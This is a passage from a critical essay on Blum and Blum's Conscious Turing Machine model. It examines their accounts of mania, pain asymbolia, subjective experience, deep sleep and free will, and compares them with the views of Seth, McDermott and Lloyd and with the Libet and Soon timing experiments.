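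The Blums use the extreme values of *d* to explain bipolar disorder. They say that when a manic machine has nothing positive left to notice, it flips from *d* = 1 to *d* = −1. But *d* is a fixed constant, and nothing in the competition rule would make it flip. If every chunk is negative at *d* = 1, they all have a strength of zero and the same tiny chance of winning. The Blums themselves describe a machine whose chunks all have equal chances as unconscious, because its attention jumps about at random. By that description, a manic machine with only negative chunks would become unconscious rather than depressed.

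The extremes of *d* also describe people poorly. Irritability is a common symptom of mania, and a manic person can feel a broken leg. The Blums infer that a reboot should help in mania too, citing a 2021 review of electroconvulsive therapy for mania. That treatment often helps, but most people recover from manic and depressive episodes without it, which they couldn't do if only a reboot could reset *d*. A disposition that drifted over weeks and rarely reached the extremes would be more realistic.

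### Pain that doesn't bother the person

People with pain asymbolia notice a pinprick and can say where and how sharp it is, but it doesn't bother them, and some laugh. The disorder usually follows damage to the insula, an area of cortex folded deep inside each side of the brain. The Blums use the disorder to distinguish knowing about a pain from suffering from it.

The machine suffers from a bloody knee only if its sketch of the knee has both labels, SELF and PAIN. Either label could be missing, so Blum and Blum predict two kinds of asymbolia. They match SELF without PAIN to the philosopher Nikola Grahek's explanation of asymbolia, and PAIN without SELF to one that Colin Klein published in 2015. They say that Philip Gerrans, in a 2024 review, finds a problem with each explanation but doesn't consider that both might be right about different patients.

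The match with Grahek is doubtful. In Grahek's account, patients recognize the sensation as pain but don't find it unpleasant, whereas a machine whose sketch has no PAIN label would not know that it was in pain. The Blums would need separate labels for the sensation and the suffering. A better match is Klein's argument that these patients have lost the capacity to care about their bodies, which would also explain why some of them don't react to threats.

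To illustrate PAIN without SELF, the Blums quote a person who feels so detached from a pain that it could be "somebody else's". They attribute the words to a typical asymbolic, citing Mauricio Sierra's 2009 book on depersonalization, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves. But the quotation is an item on the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, a questionnaire that Sierra helped develop. It is therefore evidence about depersonalization, and about asymbolia only if the two are related, as Klein suggests.

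The model also has an internal problem, because the rule that forces processors to act depends on a chunk's weight, not its labels. If the chunk about the knee has a weight of −900 and no PAIN label, all the processors will still stop their other work to deal with it, and the machine will behave as if it were in agony. To make the machine as indifferent as the patients are, the weight must be small in magnitude, but a small weight would explain the indifference even with both labels in place.

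To test the prediction, researchers would need to ask each patient whether the painful limb feels like theirs, how strong the pain is and how unpleasant it is. They could also measure sweating in response to pinpricks and threats. Patients without the SELF label should feel detached from the limb even during pleasant touch. Patients without the PAIN label should feel that the limb is theirs, react normally to pleasant touch and lack only the response to pain. It would support the Blums if patients fell into these two distinct groups, and count against them if the cases formed a continuous range. Finding enough patients would be hard. A well-known series from 1988 had only six.

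In their 2021 and 2025 papers, the Blums say that children born with pain asymbolia seldom live past the age of three. They seem to have confused asymbolia with congenital insensitivity to pain, in which people feel no pain from birth. In one form of insensitivity, mutations disable a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need. People with asymbolia have working pain receptors, as the Blums noted in 2021, and usually acquire the disorder as adults. The age of three may come from another form of insensitivity, in which children can't sweat. By a common estimate, about a fifth of these children die by that age, mostly from overheating. Pain does protect people from injury, as the Blums say, but these deaths are poor evidence for it.

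### What would be different if A2 were false?

If inspection evoked no experience, the oxygen gauge would still submit its chunks, the processors would still have to respond, and the infant would still cry and learn the word PAIN. The two rules about negative weights compel this behavior whether or not anything is felt, although Blum and Blum write that without subjective experience the machine "is not compelled to act appropriately". The machine's behavior can therefore never be evidence for A2.

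The Blums could reply that this is true of any theory that links a physical process to experience, and that an axiom should be judged by what follows from it. They describe their method as starting from a small set of reasonable assumptions and then seeing what advantages and disadvantages those assumptions have. That is fair, but it also means that any false consequence of A2 would count against it.

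Deep sleep may be such a case. The Sleep processor's chunks have an empty gist and a very large weight, as the first pain can. This weight would normally exceed the threshold for inspection, so all processors would have to inspect the chunk, and by A2 this would evoke an enormously intense primal experience. The machine would be in agony all night if the weight is negative, or in ecstasy if it is positive, yet the Blums say that it is unconscious.

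They could fix this by exempting the Sleep processor's chunks from inspection, but under A1 merely receiving those chunks would still evoke an experience. Switching off the broadcasts during deep sleep would be cleaner, since it would remove both attention and awareness. Severe pain would then need another way to wake the machine, such as a link to the Sleep processor.

A2 also fits awkwardly with the Blums' sympathy for illusionism, the view of the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish that consciousness is not what it seems to be. Illusionists deny that experiences have special, indescribable qualities, and try to explain why people are convinced that they do. The 2022 argument is enough for that purpose, because the label CONSCIOUS would convince the machine. A2 seems to add the qualities that illusionists deny.

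Blum and Blum reply that an illusion is still felt. A film consists of still images, yet viewers really have a feeling of continuous movement. The example shows that an experience can misrepresent its cause, but not that there could be an illusion of having experiences at all, which critics of illusionism find incoherent. The Blums could also treat "subjective experience" as a name for what happens in the machine during inspection. They could then be illusionists without contradiction, but A2 would be a definition, and they would have rejected the hard problem rather than solved it.

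### Whether computation is enough

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that any computation is enough for consciousness. In a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he argues that brains don't separate into software and hardware as computers do. A neuron's activity can't be cleanly separated from the living cell, which has to keep itself going. A computation is also only a sequence of steps, which can take any amount of time, while a brain has to act in continuous time. Seth thinks a simulated brain may feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. On this view, feelings come from the way an organism regulates its own body to stay alive.

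The CTM has something similar in its gauges for oxygen and fuel, and the Blums would probably say that these give it needs of its own. Seth could answer that a gauge only shows a number, and that the processors reading it don't have to maintain themselves as cells do. Seth presents his argument as a reason for doubt, not as proof that machines can't be conscious. The Blums mention his view in one sentence and don't answer it.

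The Blums do agree with Seth that simulation is not always enough. In 2022, they wrote that a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation, could simulate a CTM without feeling what it feels. The simulation would not receive the broadcast everywhere at once, as they think it must. They think engineers could build the missing arrangement of signals in metal, whereas Seth thinks what a simulation lacks is probably life.

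It is unclear how strict the simultaneity requirement is. In the 2025 version, processors inspect a chunk simultaneously if they all do so within the same tenth-of-a-second tick. A single computer could work through all 16.8 million processors in turn within that tick if it spent about six nanoseconds on each. If this computer has the experience, a fast enough simulation would be conscious after all. If it doesn't, the Blums need a stricter definition of simultaneity and a reason why experience should depend on it.

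## Why would the machine believe it has free will?

Unlike their explanation of pain, the Blums' explanation of free will does not depend on axiom A2, because a machine could believe it was free without feeling anything. They quote Samuel Johnson's statement of the puzzle: "All theory is against the freedom of the will; all experience is for it."

In the longer version of their 2022 paper, Blum and Blum define two terms, one for each half of Johnson's remark. *Free will* would be the power to choose something that physics rules out, so nobody has it. The *feeling of free will* is the conscious knowledge, when facing a choice, that one can work out the consequences of the options and pick whichever best suits one's goals. Time, memory, computing power and information limit how much one can work out. A person or a machine can have this feeling.

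The Blums add that chance doesn't let anyone escape the laws of physics. In a quantum world, those laws fix the probabilities of different actions, and a random draw from them breaks no law. Philosophers such as Robert Kane, who hold that free choices are undetermined, would object that their view requires more than one lawful outcome, not a violation of the laws. The Blums' definition leaves out this view.

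### A move in chess

The Blums give the example of a machine choosing a chess move. Several processors favor different moves. The one with the best overview of the game submits a chunk with the message that the machine has a choice and should consider the consequences carefully. Once the question "What move should I make?" reaches the stage, every processor receives it. Some submit candidate moves, and others submit questions about what would follow from them. The winning chunks reach the stage one after another until the machine settles on the move it rates best or runs out of time.

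If the world is deterministic, the past has already fixed which move the machine will make, but the machine can find out only by computing it, which takes time. While it computes, it knows that it has options and that it will take whichever it finds best, but it doesn't yet know which that is. This is the answer Blum and Blum (2022) give to Johnson in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*. They say it would hold even for a robot living in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

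Afterwards, the machine can report the part of its reasoning that reached the stage, but not the chunks that lost or the traffic through links. It can say "I don't know" about those, and the move may seem to have come from nowhere. But the move did come from inside the machine, and the Blums say the machine can rightly take credit for it.

People are often less candid than the CTM about why they chose something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as the reason. To behave like them, the CTM would need a processor that invents reasons.

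### Has the position changed?

In the June 2025 version of *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, Blum and Blum use the chess example again, but now they call the machine's freedom to choose the most useful move "free will". That looks like a reversal, but the journal version of the 2022 paper already had a similar definition:

| Text | What "free will" means | Does the machine have it? |
|---|---|---|
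| Journal version, May 2022 | Freedom to compute consequences and choose | Yes |
| Longer version, 2022 | Power to violate physics | No, only the feeling of it |
| Separate paper on free will, 2022, revised 2024 | Power to violate physics | No, but it "exercises" free will by choosing |
| *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, June 2025 | Freedom to choose the most useful option | Yes |

The Blums describe the same ability throughout and change only its name, but whether the machine's belief is true depends on that name. In their separate paper, they write that a deterministic robot can "rightly and firmly believe in its own free will", yet by their definition in that paper, the belief would be false. They also say they agree with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who calls decisions "genuinely free" when they result from conscious, unimpeded deliberation, even though they have causes. The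 2025 wording removes the contradiction and commits the Blums to compatibilism, the view that a choice can be both determined and free.

### A machine without chance

The competition for the stage uses one coin toss per match. With 16.8 million matches per tick and a lifetime of about ten billion ticks, the machine makes roughly 170 quadrillion tosses. Someone might think the machine's freedom lies in these tosses.

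The Blums use pseudorandom generators to explain why the machine would believe it has free will. They published one such generator with Michael Shub in 1986. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random "seed" into a long sequence of numbers. The Blums require that no feasible program can tell this sequence from truly random numbers, where "feasible" means that the program's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of its input.

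A pseudorandom generator can replace the coin tosses, which makes the machine deterministic once the generator's seed is set. If this change made a noticeable difference, such as making the machine play worse chess or stop claiming to be free, then running the machine would be a feasible way to tell the generator's numbers from random ones. By definition, a pseudorandom generator allows no such test. The stage and the broadcasts also work as before, so the machine still deliberates. The Blums conclude that if the random machine has free will, the deterministic one does too.

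This works only if freedom makes a difference that a feasible test could detect. Kane would reject that condition, since no test on a sequence of numbers can show whether more than one future was possible when the machine chose.

Nobody has proved that such generators exist. The Blums' own generator is secure if factoring large numbers is hard, which is unproved. Proving that any generator meets the definition would settle the P versus NP problem by showing that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. P versus NP remains open, although the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) describes a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the hardness of one logic problem that is stronger than P ≠ NP.

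The Blums could do without the assumption about pseudorandom generators. Someone could toss all the coins in advance and give the machine a list of the results. The machine would then be deterministic, and its history would be one that the random machine could have had. A pseudorandom generator only replaces this enormous list with a short seed.

### The delay before awareness

A processor's proposal becomes conscious only after it has climbed the competition tree. In the longer 2022 paper, Blum and Blum calculate that ten million processors need a tree of about 23 levels. At a tenth of a second per level, the climb takes 2.3 seconds, and the broadcast brings the total to 2.4. They note that people seem to take about this long to become aware of decisions they made unconsciously. With ten branches at each node instead of two, they put the delay at 0.7 seconds, or 0.8 with the broadcast.

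The best-known measurements of the gap between brain activity and a person's awareness of deciding differ widely. In experiments that Benjamin Libet reviewed in 1985, people flicked a wrist whenever they liked and used a clock to note when they first felt the urge. A slow build-up of brain activity called the readiness potential began about 0.55 seconds before the movement. The urge came about 0.2 seconds before the movement, so the gap was 0.35 seconds. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to press a left or right button. Patterns of brain activity predicted the choice up to seven seconds before people were aware of making it, but with only about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The Blums' 2.4 seconds is about seven times Libet's gap and a third of Soon's.

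The model can produce many other delays. For the machine with 16.8 million processors, the total including the broadcast is:

| Branches per node | Levels | Delay at 10 ticks a second | Delay at 100 ticks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 2.5 s | 0.25 s |
| 4 | 12 | 1.3 s | 0.13 s |
| 8 | 8 | 0.9 s | 0.09 s |
| 16 | 6 | 0.7 s | 0.07 s |
| 4,096 | 2 | 0.3 s | 0.03 s |

The Blums allow either clock speed, since both correspond to rhythms in the brain, and they also leave the tree's branching open. A match to any single measurement is therefore very weak evidence for the model. It would be a stronger test to set the tree using one measurement and then predict another. Sights and decisions go up the same tree, so they should take equally long. The Blums quote an estimate by Dehaene and colleagues that a stimulus takes 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to reach the point where it can become conscious.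 A two-way tree with the faster clock fits that estimate and comes fairly close to Libet's gap. It can't explain Soon's seven seconds, which would need some earlier process, such as a slow drift in the weights.

The delay doesn't mean that the machine decided before it was aware of deciding. The Blums point out that while one processor's decision is climbing the tree, other processors may have made different ones. Suppose the only serious competitors are "left" with intensity 60 and "right" with intensity 40. An observer who read both at the start and bet on "left" would be right 60% of the time, because the coin tosses that determine the winner are still to come. Soon's predictions had the same accuracy, though an imprecise measurement of a decision already made could also produce that figure. The Blums say that these experiments are not arguments for or against free will.

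### Choosing for no reason

Libet's participants had nothing to deliberate about, since one moment for flicking a wrist is as good as another. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared such arbitrary choices with deliberate ones. Participants chose between two charities. In some trials their choice affected which charity would get $1,000, and in others both would get the same amount regardless. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the deliberate ones. Maoz and colleagues suggest that it reflects random fluctuations in brain activity, which determine the choice when there is no reason to prefer either option.

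This helps the Blums in one way, because it makes Libet's results a poor guide to choices like a chess move. But it also shows how narrow their definition is. People feel free when they pick a button at random, perhaps as free as they ever do, even though they have no consequences to compare and no best option to find. The CTM can certainly make such a choice, since its competition is a lottery, but it would lack the knowledge that is supposed to constitute the feeling of freedom.

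The Blums could instead explain the feeling of freedom by the machine's knowledge that it had options and that the choice came from inside itself. Both are true even of an arbitrary choice. The ability to work out consequences would then add to the feeling without being necessary for it.

### Two other computational accounts

In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott explains free will by how a planning machine has to represent itself. In his example, a robot stands next to a bomb with a lit fuse, and its model of the situation includes a symbol, R, for itself. The model predicts that the bomb will destroy R unless R moves, so the robot changes its plan. The prediction is therefore one of the causes of what R does, and to include that cause, the model would have to contain a complete model of itself. Simulating R on a faster computer doesn't help,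 because the simulated R would also look for a faster computer to run the simulation. The robot can conclude only that R will survive if it rolls away and won't if it stays. It therefore has to treat its own action as open and everything else as caused. McDermott defines free will as making decisions with a model of this kind.

McDermott explains why a robot would believe that more than one outcome is possible. The Blums' account doesn't explain this belief, which is different from knowing that one can compute consequences. McDermott's explanation also covers arbitrary choices, as long as the robot models its options. It would fit easily into the CTM, which already plans by trying out actions on a sketch labeled SELF.

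McDermott's account also fits addiction better than the Blums' does. He describes an alcoholic who expects to drink again whatever he decides, and who loses his freedom because he no longer treats the decision as open. A CTM in the same state could still list its options and compare their consequences, so by the Blums' definition it would feel free.

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), Seth Lloyd bases his account on Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. According to a summary in *Some considerations on Determinism and Free Will* (2019), Lloyd argues that predicting one's own decision is at least about as hard as making it. A decision maker therefore doesn't know its decision until it makes it, which gives the impression of freedom. Roughly, a decision maker passes Lloyd's test if it can reason about its own behavior but can't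 predict its decisions. One that passes will tend to believe it has free will, whether or not the world is deterministic.

Blum and Blum disagree with Lloyd about what produces the feeling of free will. They attribute it to recognizing that there are options and that choosing between them takes further thought, not to unpredictability. Everyday cases support their view. People can't predict their sneezes, but they don't feel free to choose whether to sneeze. An honest official may be sure she will refuse a bribe and still feel free when she refuses it. The Blums were closer to Lloyd in both versions of their 2022 paper, where they listed the machine's ignorance among the things that generate the feeling.

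### Is not knowing the same as being free?

A critic could accept all this and still deny that the machine is free. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he has been longing to see, and then locked in. He wakes up and gladly stays, without trying to leave. He may believe that he could leave, but he is wrong. The critic would say that the chess machine is also wrong to believe it could choose among several moves, because the past allows only one and the machine hasn't yet computed which.

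A compatibilist would reply that the machine is free because its move depends on its deliberation, not because of its ignorance. If it had found a flaw in that move, it would have played another. Locke's man, by contrast, would have stayed in the locked room whatever he decided. The critic can answer that, given the same past and the same laws, the machine couldn't have found the flaw. The compatibilist doesn't think this makes the machine less free, because a machine that could choose differently for exactly the same reasons would have less control over its moves.

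The Blums' remarks about autonomy fit this reply. They count a decision as autonomous even if the machine makes it under threat of pain or death, because the machine still decides on the basis of what it knows. The decision isn't autonomous if an outside operator adds a processor whose chunks have infinite weight, so that the machine "cannot do otherwise". Taken literally, that phrase describes every deterministic machine. The phrase distinguishes the two cases only if it means that the machine would do the same thing whatever it concluded.

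An operator could also use ordinary weights, setting them at birth so that the machine's deliberation always leads to the move the operator wants. The choice would then depend on the machine's deliberation, as compatibilists require, but many people would hesitate to call it free. The Blums don't discuss this case, but they would have to explain how such an operator differs from the genes and circumstances that, in Dehaene's view, leave human decisions free.
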